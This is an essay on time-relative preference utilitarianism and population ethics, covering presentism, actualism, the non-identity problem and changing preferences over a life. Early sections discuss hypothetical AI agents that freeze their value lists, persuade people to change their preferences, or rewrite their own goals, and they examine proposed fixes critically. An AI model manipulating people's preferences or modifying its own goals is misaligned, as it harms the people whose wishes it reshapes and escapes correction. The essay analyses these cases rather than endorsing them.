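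The premise that the agent judges the change by its present count is more controversial. Mitchell Porter, commenting on *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, thought that only a badly programmed agent would freeze its list. The time-relative rule can give a history different values at different times, while the frozen version always gives it the value that the original gives it at time 0, so the two are different functions. Porter remarked that "current utility function" is ambiguous when the function depends on time. It might mean the ranking that the rule produces at time 0, or the whole rule, including the instruction to update the list. If the agent's goal is the whole rule, replacing that rule doesn't look like a good way to pursue the goal.

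This reply works only if the agent cares at time 0 about something other than what Ana and Ben want. Being determined to follow the time-relative rule at every choice isn't enough, because binding itself is one of the agent's options at time 0, and the rule ranks that option first.

The agent might care about the sum of the counts at all times. The graveyard then scores 14 + 4 = 18 and the playground scores 6 + 15 = 21, with Ben counted twice because he is alive for both choices. The agent therefore plans a playground from the start and has no reason to bind itself. But at time 0 it also cares what people will want at time 1. If it persuades Ben to give the graveyard 12 by then, the graveyard's total rises to 26. This agent is consistent, but it has the incentive to change people that led Wei Dai to look for an alternative to the timeless rule.

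A better possibility is that it cares about who decides. An official who believes in elections, for example, won't cancel the next one, even to protect a policy present voters love, because she thinks the voters of the day should decide. An agent like this would refuse to bind itself. It would also have no reason to persuade Ben, since in its view a decision that follows his new preferences is no better than one that follows his old ones.

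This seems to be what Porter's reply needs. But the agent must then care enough about letting later people decide to outweigh the 8 points Ana and Ben would lose, and neither of them need share this concern. The agent therefore no longer ranks outcomes only by the summed utilities of the people alive when it chooses. Porter is right that an agent can have a date-dependent goal that gives it no reason to freeze its list, but that goal is not the time-relative rule Wei Dai defined.

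Andreou writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) that the puzzles in that literature mostly concern people with lasting projects, such as saving for retirement, whose separate choices serve those projects badly. If someone changed so much over time that she had no lasting concerns, inconsistency might be inevitable. The official has a lasting concern, unlike an agent that at each moment wants only what the people then alive want.

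In *Where do selfish values come from?* (November 2011), Wei Dai returned to the step from a changing goal to a frozen one. He imagines an agent that starts out caring about everyone and, each time it observes something, stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation. A machine that judged itself by its current values would keep a static copy of them. A human in the same position might decide that the changes had been a mistake and try to undo them. Wei Dai did not know whether we should freeze our values, rewind them or leave them as they are. Someone who finds the time-relative rule unstable could similarly freeze the list of people who count, or conclude that letting the date matter was a mistake and go back to counting everyone who ever lives.

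### Letting one generation decide

Wei Dai doubted that a utilitarian would be happy with the fixed-date rule, under which the people alive at some arbitrary time determine the whole future. In the graveyard example, an agent that freezes its list at time 0 will keep the graveyard for ever, while an agent that first gets the chance at time 1 will build the playground and keep that for ever. The argument for freezing is the same on both dates, so it doesn't favour either generation's preferences. Because any delay might change the list, the agent will want to freeze it at once, so T₀ will be whatever day somebody happens to give it the ability.

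Some readers thought this was fine. In the comments on the post, wedrifid answered that the fixed-date rule gives the right outcome, and that it at least seems coherent enough to put into practice without a catastrophe. Many people alive now have altruistic preferences about future people, and these go into the sum, so the future gets some weight.

In the example, suppose that Ben at time 0 cares about Cleo's future preference for the playground as much as she will herself. This adds 9 to his utility for the playground, which now wins by 15 to 14. The agent plans a playground at time 0 and builds it at time 1, without reversing its decision. The timeless rule also recommends this, and the agent hasn't had to count anyone who doesn't exist yet.

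But it works out this neatly only because Ben cares about Cleo to exactly the right degree. If he cares half as much, he adds 4.5, and the graveyard wins by 14 to 10.5. Cleo's preference counts twice if Ana cares about her as much as Ben does, and not at all if neither of them cares. Living people may also care about their descendants without caring what those descendants prefer. For example, a man may be devoted to his grandchildren and want them to take over the family shop, but counting his preference won't help a granddaughter who wants to be a dentist.

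wedrifid more or less accepted this, and called future people lucky if the present ones happen to care about them. The defence does not come from a utilitarian. wedrifid's stated moral philosophy is that the universe should maximise wedrifid's own utility, with altruism and cooperation following from that. Another commenter, jimmy, took a similar view. He wanted an AI to maximise his utility, which already gives other people as much weight as he thinks they should have. Any further weight would be a matter of cooperation, and the people alive at the time are the easiest ones to cooperate with.

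This gives living people a reason to accept the fixed-date rule, but not a reason to think it is fair to everyone it affects. A reader called amcknight asked why the universe should maximise wedrifid's utility and not amcknight's, since happening to be oneself didn't seem a good enough reason. Another reader replied by asking why moral philosophy couldn't be arbitrary. An egoist can perhaps accept an arbitrary choice, but that is harder for someone who became a preference utilitarian because everyone's preferences seemed to matter equally.

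Kutta offered a more ambitious defence, arguing that people already care about everything that ought to count, and that adding anything else to the sum would be as arbitrary as adopting the goals of a random AI that wants to make paperclips. If so, it is no accident that the altruism of living people covers everything that ought to count. But this assumes that nothing matters unless somebody alive now cares about it, and anyone who thinks Cleo's preferences matter in their own right will deny that.

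### Armstrong's patch

In the same discussion, Stuart Armstrong suggested a "simple hack" to stop an AI from trying to change what people want. The AI would judge its decisions by how well they satisfy people's current preferences, and ignore how they change those preferences. A large penalty for deaths would discourage it from killing anyone. In Armstrong's example, an AI deciding whether to industrialise a primitive tribe would go by what the tribe wants now. If it went ahead, it would base its next decisions on what the industrialised tribe wanted.

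Apart from the penalty, this is the same as the time-relative rule. JustinShovelain asked what would stop the AI from immediately changing itself to care only about people's current preferences. That change would score very highly by those preferences and would hardly affect what anyone wants, so Armstrong's restriction doesn't discourage it.

The penalty for deaths has its own problems. The commenter arbimote imagined an AI that saves a person's life by freezing them. The person isn't dead, so the AI incurs no penalty. But a frozen person has no current preferences, so the AI can ignore them from then on.

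We could try to repair this by using the preferences the patient had before being frozen. But then the agent gives weight to preferences that nobody currently has, and we need a reason to count the patient's and not Ana's. The obvious reason is that the patient may wake up. In that case, whether someone counts today depends on what doctors will be able to do in the future, which the agent may partly control.

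The size of the penalty is also hard to choose. Elsewhere in the discussion, Christian Szegedy proposed ranking options first by whether they involve killing, and only then by how well they satisfy preferences. Nick Tarleton replied that in any realistic case, tiny differences in the probability of killing someone would then override everything else. Yet we drive to the shops for convenience, although driving might kill somebody. So the penalty presumably has to be finite, which means a large enough gain in satisfaction can outweigh it.

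arbimote had a more general worry as well. Satisfying what people want may unavoidably change what they want, in ways too complicated for them to foresee or for the AI to explain to them. The tribe may welcome each new machine and end up with a way of life that it would have refused at the start. LauraABJ, who had a friend who used to be addicted to heroin, feared that a few rounds of maximising changing preferences would leave everyone in something like that state. She also saw the difficulty with the alternative, since fixing the preferences of people living today would leave no room for growth.

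Armstrong conceded that the patch was simple and well defined but didn't work, at least not as he had hoped. An earlier version, for a machine that answers one question and then stops, had worked reasonably well. This makes sense, because a machine that makes only one choice has no later choices to protect from changes to the list.

Wei Dai told wedrifid that he wasn't a utilitarian and had written the post because he wanted to see utilitarianism in its most coherent form. In November 2025 he published *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize*, a list of problems that he had spent years trying to make clearer to himself and others. It includes utilitarianism under problems with specific philosophical and alignment ideas. The entry is just that word, with links to two earlier pieces, and offers no solution. A commenter asked whether anyone outside the circle of the Machine Intelligence Research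 Institute, an AI safety organisation, had made progress on any of the listed problems. Wei Dai replied that not a lot came to mind. He mentioned work on decision theory, on trade between agents who cannot communicate, and on one proposed method of training AI systems.

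## People who will be born later

At time 0, the time-relative rule leaves Cleo out of the sum, although she will be born whatever the agent does and may live beside the plot for decades. Population ethics is the study of choices that affect who will exist and how many people there will be. Philosophers in this field have proposed several ways to restrict which people count, three of which are easy to confuse.

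- Presentism about moral standing: only people alive at the time of the choice count.
- Actualism: only people who exist in the actual history, at whatever time, count.
- Necessitarianism: only people who exist whichever option the agent chooses count.

The time-relative rule is presentist in this sense, which is unrelated to the metaphysical claim, also called presentism, that only the present exists. All three views are what Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, calls person-affecting views, on which the moral importance of someone's welfare depends on when or whether that person exists. Most of this literature is about sums of welfare rather than of preference satisfaction, but either sum requires deciding whom to include. In the numerical cases below, a life worth living gets a positive number and a life worse than no life at all gets a negative one.

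The three views give different lists when we vary how Cleo comes to exist.

| Case | Presentism | Actualism | Necessitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleo will be born whatever the agent does | Cleo doesn't count | Cleo counts | Cleo counts |
| Cleo will be born only if the agent builds more houses | Cleo doesn't count | Cleo counts if the agent builds them | Cleo doesn't count |
| Either Cleo or Dora will be born, depending on the choice | Neither counts | Whichever is born counts | Neither counts |

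Presentists also disagree with actualists and necessitarians about the dead. Ana is dead at time 1, so presentists cannot count her then. Actualists and necessitarians can, because she exists at some time in every history still open to the agent.

### Nobody to complain

Thornley describes a donor with $4,500. One charity would use it to save a child from malaria, and the child would live another 70 good years. Another would use it to raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten quadrillion. If survival would lead to a hundred quadrillion good lives of 70 years each, the second gift adds 700 years of good life on average and the first only 70. A natural reason to choose the malaria charity anyway is that the child exists now, while nearly all the people who would live those future lives might never exist.

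The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up the thought by saying that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, bases a similar view on complaints. Suppose you can, without making anyone worse off, press a button that would create Eve, who would have sixty years of happiness and no suffering. If you don't press it, Eve never exists, so she has no complaint. A drowning stranger whom you fail to rescue does have one. A second button would create Zeke, who would have sixty years of suffering and no happiness. Pressing that button is wrong, because Zeke would then exist and have good reason to complain.

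This seems to be the best argument for restricting whose preferences count, but it doesn't support counting only those of the living. Neither Zeke nor Eve is alive when you decide about the buttons. Cleo, who will be born anyway, will also be there to object if the agent treats her badly. A presentist has no grounds to object to creating Zeke unless somebody already alive would mind.

Some defenders of the slogan add that existing cannot be better for Eve than never existing. *Can the Person Affecting Restriction Solve the Problems in Population Ethics?* (Arrhenius 2009) quotes Broome's argument that if living were better for her, never living would have been worse for her, but had she never lived, there would have been no Eve for it to be worse for. Arrhenius points out that the same reasoning would show that Zeke's life can't be worse for him than never existing, which undermines the objection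 to creating him.

Spencer, in *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission*, suggests a solution by analogy with preferences. A miserable person can prefer a history in which he never exists, even though he would have no preferences in that history. The formulas for the three rules allow this, because uᵢ(w) ranks whole histories, which can include ones without person i. Eve could likewise prefer the history in which she exists. Her case differs from the miserable person's because, if she is never created, nobody holds her preference.

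### A curriculum for unborn children

Much ordinary work benefits people who have not been born yet. tlevin (2022), in *Common-sense cases where "hypothetical future people" matter*, imagines an official who spends a year writing a new kindergarten curriculum that makes children happier and helps them learn. Because of approval and teacher training, the first lessons come six years later. Most of the pupils are five, so they did not exist when the official wrote the curriculum, and on a presentist view their benefit gave no reason to write it. A presentist friend might have advised the official to write a second-grade curriculum instead, because those pupils had already been born.

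In another of tlevin's cases, a hiker leaves broken glass on a path and comes back ten years later to see a child cut herself on it. The hiker learns that she is eight and concludes, with relief, that leaving the glass wasn't wrong because she hadn't been born yet.

A presentist could reply that living people want good kindergartens and safe paths, and that these preferences count. They do count. But as with Ben's concern for Cleo, the value of a kindergarten curriculum would then depend on how much adults six years earlier cared about five-year-olds, which seems odd.

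Michael Plant, commenting on the post, called the cases uncharitable because they ignore the stronger person-affecting views. tlevin agreed that the cases don't refute other versions, and said that the aim was to answer something people actually say. Another commenter, Noah Scales, described how a person-affecting view might avoid the problem. In Scales's view, it makes sense to give people moral status before conception if you believe that some population will exist and benefit, but not if their existence is up to you.

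Robi Rahman then asked whether we should count the people not yet born whom sea walls will save, but not the children those people go on to have. Scales agreed that this was the right comparison when deciding whether to build. This view is close to necessitarianism, and it gives the kindergarten pupils full weight as long as the same children would have been born without the new curriculum.

### Doing damage and then repairing it

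Presentism can also be bad for the people it counts. Suppose that at time 0 a town can dump its waste in an old quarry, which would make its existing residents 2 units better off. The waste would later get into a well and make a child 10 units worse off. The child will be born before time 1 whatever the town does. At time 1 the town can clean out the quarry and spare the child the whole loss, but this would make the same residents 6 units worse off.

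| Course of action | Existing residents | Child | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't tip | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tip and leave it | 2 | −10 | −8 |
| Tip and clean up | −4 | 0 | −4 |

A naive agent with the time-relative rule dumps the waste in the quarry, because at time 0 only the residents count and they gain 2. By time 1 the child is alive and counts too. The agent now cleans up, because the residents lose 6 but this spares the child a loss of 10. The residents end at −4 and the child at 0. If the agent had left the quarry alone, everyone would have had 0, so the residents are worse off and the child is no better off.

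A sophisticated agent foresees that tipping would lead to a clean-up and leave the residents at −4, so it doesn't tip. This is the right result, but the agent reaches it only because the residents would bear the loss from cleaning up. If that loss were 12, the agent would not clean up at time 1, since doing so would save the child only 10. Knowing this at time 0, it would tip the waste and leave the child to lose 10. The child is therefore safe when the damage is fairly easy to repair, but not when repair is very difficult or impossible.

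Even with the original figure for repair, the agent would like to make repair impossible. Suppose it can give up 1 unit of the residents' utility for a contract that forbids anyone to dig in the quarry. The residents then gain 2 − 1 = 1, which is better than 0, and the child loses 10. The agent would give up anything up to 2 units for such a contract. So at time 0 it would use resources to stop itself from helping a child it knows it will want to help at time 1.

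Actualists and necessitarians avoid this problem because they count the child from the start. They rank the options by the last column and leave the quarry alone for the sake of both the child and the residents.

### When rightness depends on what we do

Actualism has a different difficulty. We cannot know who all the actual people are until we know which option the agent will choose, but who they are helps determine which option is right.

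Spencer considers a choice between creating a person called Misery, whose life would be miserable, and creating nobody. The version of actualism at issue, which the philosopher Caspar Hare called strong actualism, judges every option by its effects on the people who in fact exist. Whether creating Misery is permissible therefore depends on whether we do it. If we do, Misery is an actual person for whom not existing would have been better, so we have done wrong. If we don't, nobody actual is affected either way, so creating Misery would have been permissible.

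A similar thing happens with Joy, who would be happy. If we create Joy, we were obliged to, because Joy exists and is better off for it. If we don't, both options were permissible. Spencer is content with this result, since it means that nobody ever does wrong by not creating Joy. But he thinks a permission can't disappear when we use it. When we must create either Misery or someone even more miserable, strong actualism has the absurd implication that, whichever person we create, we should have created the other.

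His amendment, "stable actualism", removes such permissions by counting any act that would be wrong if performed as wrong even if nobody performs it. Creating Misery is then wrong whether or not anyone does it, which is the correct verdict.

Spencer's amendment still lets some acts make themselves right, which matters for an agent that can choose whom to create. Suppose it can either arrange for Dora's birth and keep the graveyard, or let Cleo be born and build the playground. An absent person counts as zero. If the agent chooses Dora, the list is Ana, Ben and Dora, and the graveyard wins by 23 to 6. If it chooses Cleo, the list is Ana, Ben and Cleo, and the playground wins by 15 to 14. Each choice is right if the agent makes it. Actualism therefore gives the agent no reason to avoid replacing people with others who are easier to satisfy, since choosing the replacements makes them actual.

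### Alice and Bob

In *The Need for Merely Possible People*, Gustafsson (2024) argues that ignoring merely possible people can leave actual people worse off. He is responding to W. V. Quine's proposal to count only the interests of actual people. In his first two cases, an agent can either stop, so that only Alice ever exists, or go on to choose between favouring Bob and favouring Alice.

| | Stop | Go on, favour Bob | Go on, favour Alice |
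|---|---|---|---|
| Case One | Alice 3 | Alice 2, Bob 5 | Alice 4, Bob 1 |
| Case Two | Alice 2 | Alice 1, Bob 7 | Alice 3, no Bob |

In both cases the agent will stop, but it knows that it would favour Bob if it reached the second choice. If it reached that choice in Case One, Bob would exist either way, so he would count, and favouring him would win by 7 to 5. At the first choice, only Alice counts, because the agent is going to stop and Bob will never exist. Stopping gives her 3 and going on would give her 2, so the theory requires the agent to stop. But if the agent had gone on and favoured Alice, she would have had 4. By following the theory at every step, the agent leaves the only person who counts worse off than if it had done the opposite at every step.

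Case Two avoids the possible objection that the comparison isn't quite fair because Bob would also have existed in the better outcome. At the second choice, favouring Bob would win by 8 to 3, and at the first choice, stopping is better for Alice by 2 to 1. The agent therefore stops, and Alice has 2. If the agent had gone on and favoured Alice, she would have had 3, and the population would have been exactly the same.

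Choosing naively, without predicting later choices, can also leave Alice worse off. In Case One, the agent goes on, hoping to give Alice 4, but then Bob counts and the agent favours him. Alice ends with 2, when stopping would have given her 3. Case Two no longer causes trouble, so Gustafsson constructs a third case, with up to three choices. Stopping at once gives Alice 1. The best available plan for Alice is to go on and give her 2 and Bob −8, so the agent should go on. Once Bob counts, though, his −8 makes that plan terrible, and the best remaining outcome is one where Bob never exists and Alice has −1. An agent who follows the theory therefore ends up with Alice alone at −1, although stopping would have led to Alice alone at 1.

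Gustafsson also considers fixing the list of people who count by what is actual at the start, so that Bob would not count even if the agent reached the second choice. But an agent facing that choice would then have to regard its own situation as not actual. The agent could also make Bob worse off for no reason, because if Alice got 2 either way, it would be indifferent between giving Bob 5 and giving him 1.

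A necessitarian agent has the same problem in Case One, where Bob is optional at the first choice and certain to exist at the second. It avoids the problem in Case Two, because Bob remains optional throughout and so never counts. An agent with the timeless rule avoids these reversals, but it would go on and favour Bob in both cases, leaving Alice with 2 in Case One and 1 in Case Two. People are attracted to restrictions because they want to avoid this sort of sacrifice.

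Necessitarianism also has the odd result that an option nobody takes can stop someone from counting. Suppose a couple are choosing between two flats, the cheaper of which has lead in its pipes, and would have the same child in either. If having no child is not an option, the child counts and they should avoid the lead. But if they could also decide to have no child, the child's existence is no longer certain, and the harm from the lead no longer counts when they compare the flats.

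### Choosing between different people

These cases assume that we can keep track of who will exist. Over long periods, almost any large decision changes who will exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, even a split-second delay in conception would probably involve a different sperm and egg, and so produce a different person. If a policy affects when people meet and have children, then after enough generations everyone alive will be someone who would not have existed without it.

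Pummer adapts one of Parfit's examples to climate change. Cutting carbon emissions would be slightly worse for each of the eight billion people alive now, but would lead to much better lives for the trillions who live two centuries from now and later. Those trillions would also be different people from the ones who would live if we carried on as usual. The people born if we carry on would still have lives worth living, and they would never have existed if we had cut emissions. The non-identity problem is that carrying on seems wrong, even though it is hard to see what complaint these people have.

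For a presentist, only the eight billion people alive now matter, so we should carry on. If nobody in the distant future exists under both policies, necessitarianism also implies that we should carry on. The actualist result again depends on what we do, since the people who exist if we carry on would not have existed otherwise.

*The Person-Affecting Restriction, Comparativism, and the Moral Status of Potential People* (Arrhenius 2003) discusses another of Parfit's cases, in which there is money for only one of two medical programmes. The first would test pregnant women and treat a condition that would otherwise disable the children they are carrying. The second would test women before they conceive and advise those with a temporary condition to wait two months, so that they have different children without the disability. Each programme would mean a thousand fewer disabled children, and Parfit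 thought them equally good. A necessitarian has to prefer the first, because only the first benefits children who would exist whether or not it went ahead. A presentist who decides before any of the children exist sees no benefit to a child in either.

We could accept that carrying on as usual is not wrong. But Arrhenius's 2009 paper includes a case with two possible futures, one in which everyone has an excellent life and one in which everyone has a hellish life, with different people in each. If present people do equally well in both, a view that ignores people who exist in only one outcome cannot rank the excellent future above the hellish one. Counting the bad lives but not the good ones solves this case, but it doesn't help if we replace the hellish lives with lives barely worth living.

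Pummer's own solution counts suffering even within lives that are worth living. Amy would have sixty years of happiness and six months of suffering. Her suffering gives us some reason not to create her, and her happiness can make creating her permissible but can't require it. We should therefore cut emissions if the people who would live after the cuts would suffer less than the people who would live without them. This preserves the verdicts about Eve and Zeke, and it probably applies to most real climate policy, since a damaged climate causes a good deal of suffering. But suppose the worse future contained less happiness but no extra suffering, such as forty pleasant years per person instead of ninety. Pummer's requirement based on suffering would then give us no reason to choose the better future.

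Other views, called "wide" views, pair different people as counterparts. Thornley explains that if we must create either a person with welfare 100 or a different person with welfare 1, these views treat the choice as if it concerned one person and require us to create the first. This gives the intuitive answer but loses some of the original motivation, because creating the better-off person isn't better for anyone.

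The timeless rule needs no pairing, but it can rank an enormous population with lives barely worth living above a smaller one with very good lives, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Person-affecting views are appealing in large part because they seem to avoid this.

### Splitting Anna

Thornley argues that they avoid it only because people don't divide like amoebae. In a variant of another of Parfit's cases, surgeons split Anna's brain and put each half into a replica of her body. Two people, Lefty and Righty, wake up with her memories and character. If the surgeons don't operate, Anna's life has welfare 80. If they split her, she has 70 before the operation, and Lefty and Righty have 100 each afterwards.

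Anyone who holds a person-affecting view must decide whether Lefty and Righty are extra people, like Eve. If both are, we may leave Anna unsplit, and on stricter versions of the view we must, because 80 is more than 70. But splitting seems good for Anna. If only Lefty survived the operation, Anna would presumably be glad to go on to a life of 100, and it is hard to see how a second survivor would make things worse for her. Treating only Lefty or only Righty as extra is arbitrary when the two halves of the brain are alike.

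We might give each of them half weight, which makes splitting better by 170 to 80. Thornley gives a second set of numbers for this proposal.

| | Anna | Lefty | Righty | Total at half weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 80 | – | – | 80 |
| Unequal split | 10 | 90 | 10 | 60 |
| Equal split | 10 | 60 | 60 | 70 |

The unequal split seems better for Anna than no split, because she and Lefty alone have 100 between them. The equal split seems better than the unequal one, because Righty gains 50 and Lefty loses only 30. So the equal split should be better for Anna than no split, but at half weight it comes out worse.

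The remaining answer is that neither successor is an extra person and both count in full. But if we add up welfare, we should then divide people who have wonderful lives into successors whose lives are barely worth living, provided there are enough successors. We may also have to split a happy person to create another happy person instead of relieving someone else's suffering. Person-affecting views were supposed to avoid these results.

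Someone could object to adding up people's welfare and propose combining it in another way. Thornley replies that the same change would also help views that count everyone, so it gives no reason to count only some people. A better objection is that splitting, unlike ordinary procreation, benefits someone who already exists. When the question is whether the present generation should make large sacrifices for a small chance of many happy successors, Thornley admits to having no further arguments against this objection, and simply doesn't find that this difference matters much. The objection is weaker when the benefit to Anna comes at the expense of someone else who is suffering.

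The time-relative rule gives a simpler answer because it adds up preferences. When the choice is made, it counts Anna's preference about the operation, and we can apply it without settling whether she would survive as Lefty, as Righty or as both. But the difficulty returns after the operation, when Lefty and Righty are both alive and the rule counts the preferences of each. If both want what Anna wanted, her preference now counts twice. That gives anyone who wants more influence over the town's later decisions a reason to have the operation.

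### McMahan's time-relative interests

Parfit concluded from cases like this that what matters in survival is psychological relations, which can be stronger or weaker, rather than identity. The philosopher Jeff McMahan built on this idea in his time-relative account of interests, which is easy to confuse with the time-relative rule. An interest, in McMahan's sense, is something that would be good for an individual, whether or not she prefers it. The strength of her present interest in a later benefit depends on the size of the benefit and on how closely her present mind is connected with her mind at that later time, for instance through memory, character and continuing consciousness.

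A late fetus has very weak connections of this kind to the adult it could become. On McMahan's account, it therefore has only a weak interest in living on, and its death is a much smaller misfortune for it than a twenty-year-old woman's death would be for her, even though the fetus loses more years of life.

This concerns how strong an individual's present interest is, and doesn't imply that only present interests count. Suppose someone injures a fetus in a way that will make the rest of its life worse. The fetus has little interest at the time in avoiding the injury, but McMahan holds that the injury can still be seriously wrong because it may frustrate strong interests the person will have later. An agent following the time-relative rule would count those later interests only so far as somebody already alive cared about them.

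## People whose preferences change during their lives

When people's preferences change, the timeless rule still requires a way to combine what each person wants at different times into a single uᵢ(w). The time-relative rule doesn't require this, but what it recommends can change whenever someone's preferences do, even if nobody is born or dies.

In an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, you live adventurously in your youth and think this much better than the quiet life you expect to have in old age. When you are old you live quietly, and by then you think this better than the adventure. We could say that youth was better for you by your youthful standards and old age was better by your later ones. But then, as Bykvist points out, we can't say whether your life got better or worse.

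### The attitudinal matrix

Bykvist's attitudinal matrix is a table of the attitudes a person has at each time (rows) towards each period of life (columns). A positive number means that you favour the period, a negative number that you dislike it, and zero that you are neutral. Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, uses these numbers for Nagel's case:

| | Towards youth | Towards old age |
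|---|---|---|
| Attitudes in youth | 10 | −5 |
| Attitudes in old age | −3 | 7 |

If we score a period by all the attitudes you have during it, we add along the rows. Youth gets 10 − 5 = 5 and old age gets −3 + 7 = 4. If we score it by all the attitudes you ever have towards it, we add down the columns, and youth gets 10 − 3 = 7 while old age gets −5 + 7 = 2. If we count only your attitude towards each period while you are living through it, we use the numbers on the diagonal, and youth gets 10 while old age gets 7.

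Youth comes out best by all three methods here, but with other numbers the methods can give different answers. Bykvist defends the diagonal, a view he calls "diagonalism". His main reason is that a period of your life can hardly be good for you if you are indifferent to it while you are living it. The method also works for people who can't imagine other parts of their lives. A small child may have no view of middle age, and a middle-aged woman may remember nothing of being three, but we can still compare how the child feels about childhood with how the woman feels about middle age.

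Diagonalism can contradict a preference you have all your life. Suppose a student hates her student years (−2) but dreads working life even more (−4). Once she is working, she likes it (2) but remembers her student years even more fondly (4). At both times she prefers being a student, yet diagonalism ranks working life higher, by 2 to −2. Bykvist thinks this is the right answer, because the student disliked the first period when she was in it and liked the second.

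He also shows that deferring to the people involved can lead in a circle. Suppose we rank one period above another whenever you prefer it during both of them. Now take someone with these attitudes:

| | Towards school | Towards work | Towards retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes at school | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Attitudes at work | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Attitudes in retirement | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Both at school and at work, she prefers school to work. Both at work and in retirement, she prefers work to retirement. But both in retirement and at school, she prefers retirement to school, so each period is better than the next and the last is better than the first. Diagonalism ranks all three equally, because she gives each a 2 while living through it.

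Attitudes to other times still matter on Bykvist's view, but only to how well a whole life goes. We often want things to happen in a certain order. Someone may prefer a relationship that starts badly and ends well to one that starts well and ends badly, and we have to look at more than one moment to tell whether she got what she wanted. Similarly, a writer might finish her great work and fall into a coma just before it is published. Bykvist thinks its publication makes her life better as a whole, but not at any particular time.

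Anyone who wants to use diagonalism in the timeless rule, which ranks whole histories, would still need to know how much the writer's wish adds to her life compared with her enjoyment of an ordinary day. Bykvist doesn't settle this, but he suggests that it may depend on how long she had the wish, where it came from, how closely her mind at the two times is connected, and whether what she wanted was worth wanting.

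### Moreno's reply

Moreno thinks the dispute between rows and columns confuses two questions. Suppose you receive a watch and a ring when you are young and keep both for life. When you are young, you value the watch at 10 and the ring at −5. When you are old, you value the watch at −3 and the ring at 7. One question is how well the two objects together suit you while you are young, and the answer is 5. The other is how good the watch is for you over your whole life, and the answer is 7. These questions are plainly different, but the difference is harder to see with periods of life, because a period is both a time at which you have attitudes and a thing you have attitudes about.

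The rows show how well off you are during a period, and the columns show how good that period is for you. The diagonal shows neither. Moreno suspects it appeals to us because we misread the other numbers. A young man who loves grapes may say that he would like grapes in old age, though he knows he will no longer enjoy them by then. Most likely he is only imagining eating them now, and doesn't care whether his older self gets any. If all his attitudes to other times are like this, only the diagonal describes anything that happens to him. But if a young woman really minds that she will be living quietly at seventy, Moreno sees no reason to ignore this when we ask how well off she is at twenty.

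This warning is useful because we need to know which kind of attitude someone has. But the rows also have an odd implication, which Bykvist illustrates with a child who grows up in adversity and longs for a better life. She dislikes her childhood (−1) and favours the good life that she will have later (2). Adding along the row gives her childhood a score of 1, as if she had been fairly well off all along. Moreno replies to a similar case that hope for the future may have made the early years worth living. It may have, but the row counts the better life whether or not she had any hope of getting it, and hope would have comforted her even if that life had never come.

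Moreno's two scores at least give the same total for a whole life. In Nagel's case, the rows add up to 5 + 4 = 9 and the columns to 7 + 2 = 9. Moreno thinks the scores are useful for different decisions. To visit a friend when she most needs comforting, you would look for the row with the lowest total. To decide whether to add a further period to someone's life, you would look at the column for that period.

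The second piece of advice needs a qualification. A life of adventurous youth alone would score 10. Adding old age lowers the total to 9, even though the old-age column is positive, because doing so adds the second row as well as the second column. The column shows the full effect of adding a period only if the older person has no feelings about the earlier years.

### Choosing for a later self

*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes Fernando, whose pension scheme offers to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities once he retires. If he accepts, he can't change his mind. He would like to accept, but he knows that by the time he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children.

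On the simplest version of what Parfit called the present-aim theory, Fernando should do whatever best satisfies the preferences he has now, so he should accept. If he now wants his older self to be free to decide, that present preference counts, but the later preference has no weight of its own. When he retires, the same theory will imply that he should get the money back if he can, so he may spend part of his life trying to undo commitments he made earlier.

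As Sarch notes, Hare agreed that only your desires at a given moment determine what it is rational for you to do then. But his requirement of prudence restricts what those desires should be. Fernando's wish to give his pension to charity is a now-for-then preference, so it doesn't count as far as prudence is concerned. He should now form a preference that matches the one he will have when he retires, and turn the offer down. Morally, perhaps he should still accept, for the sake of the people the charities would help. In Nagel's case, Hare would count the 10 and the 7 on the diagonal.

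In *Prudence*, Bricker (1980) counts the preferences a person has at every time in their life. He imagines a man who achieves everything he set out to do when he was young, but looks back on it with disgust in old age. Bricker thinks that neither the young man's preferences nor the old man's should alone decide how well the life went. It would have gone better if it had satisfied both, and worse if it had satisfied neither. For Fernando, this means comparing how strongly he holds each preference and for how long.

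Bricker shows that adding up the utility someone gives to a history at every time in his life can favour a life he has never preferred. In Bricker's example, a man with incurable cancer can end his life now, at fifty, or live through another year of severe decline, which he has always thought would be worthless. Every year, he gives the shorter life 101 and the longer one 100. The shorter life totals 5,050 over fifty years, but the longer one totals 5,100 because he has one more year in which to value it. Bricker takes the average instead, which gives the shorter life 101 and the longer one 100. An average of this kind could supply the single uᵢ(w) that the timeless rule needs.

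It would also bring back the timeless rule's problem with persuasion. Bricker considers a philosopher whose only job offer is in Wyoming, and who would otherwise drive a taxi in New York. He hates the idea of country life, and would still hate it if he drove the taxi. But if he moved, he would soon prefer rodeos to symphonies, and would be far more satisfied than he would be driving the taxi. Bricker thinks moving would be prudent, because he judges each life by the preferences the man would have in that life.

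It seems worse to judge both lives by whichever preferences the man ends up with. Bricker imagines a pill that would make a man a miserable slave but also make him always prefer what actually happens to anything that might have happened. Judged by his preferences after taking the pill, he was right to take it. Bricker's method avoids this conclusion because the man would give his life a negative score if he were a slave and a positive score if he hadn't taken the pill.

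But there could also be a complacency pill, which makes whoever takes it completely satisfied with life whatever happens, and Bricker's method seems to recommend taking it. He replies that he would doubt whether the complacent person was still him, since a sharp enough break in someone's preferences amounts to death. This may be right about the pill, but it doesn't help with smaller changes. The philosopher is still the same person after he moves to Wyoming, and Ben would be too if he were persuaded to like a graveyard.

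### Pettigrew's weighted average

Pettigrew treats a person's past, present and future selves as a group whose preferences have to be combined. He thinks the person should decide using their present beliefs about what will happen, but a weighted average of what their different selves want.

His main example is Aneri, who must choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. She values conformity a little more than making her own decisions, but a police officer has very little room to do so, so she now gives the police job a utility of 3 and the conservation job 5. People's values tend to adapt to their work, however. If she joined the police, she would come to value conformity more and would give that job 10. If she became a conservation officer, her values would not change and she would still give that job 5.

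Suppose Aneri ignores her past selves, gives her present self a share α of the weight, and gives her future self the rest. Then the two options are worth:

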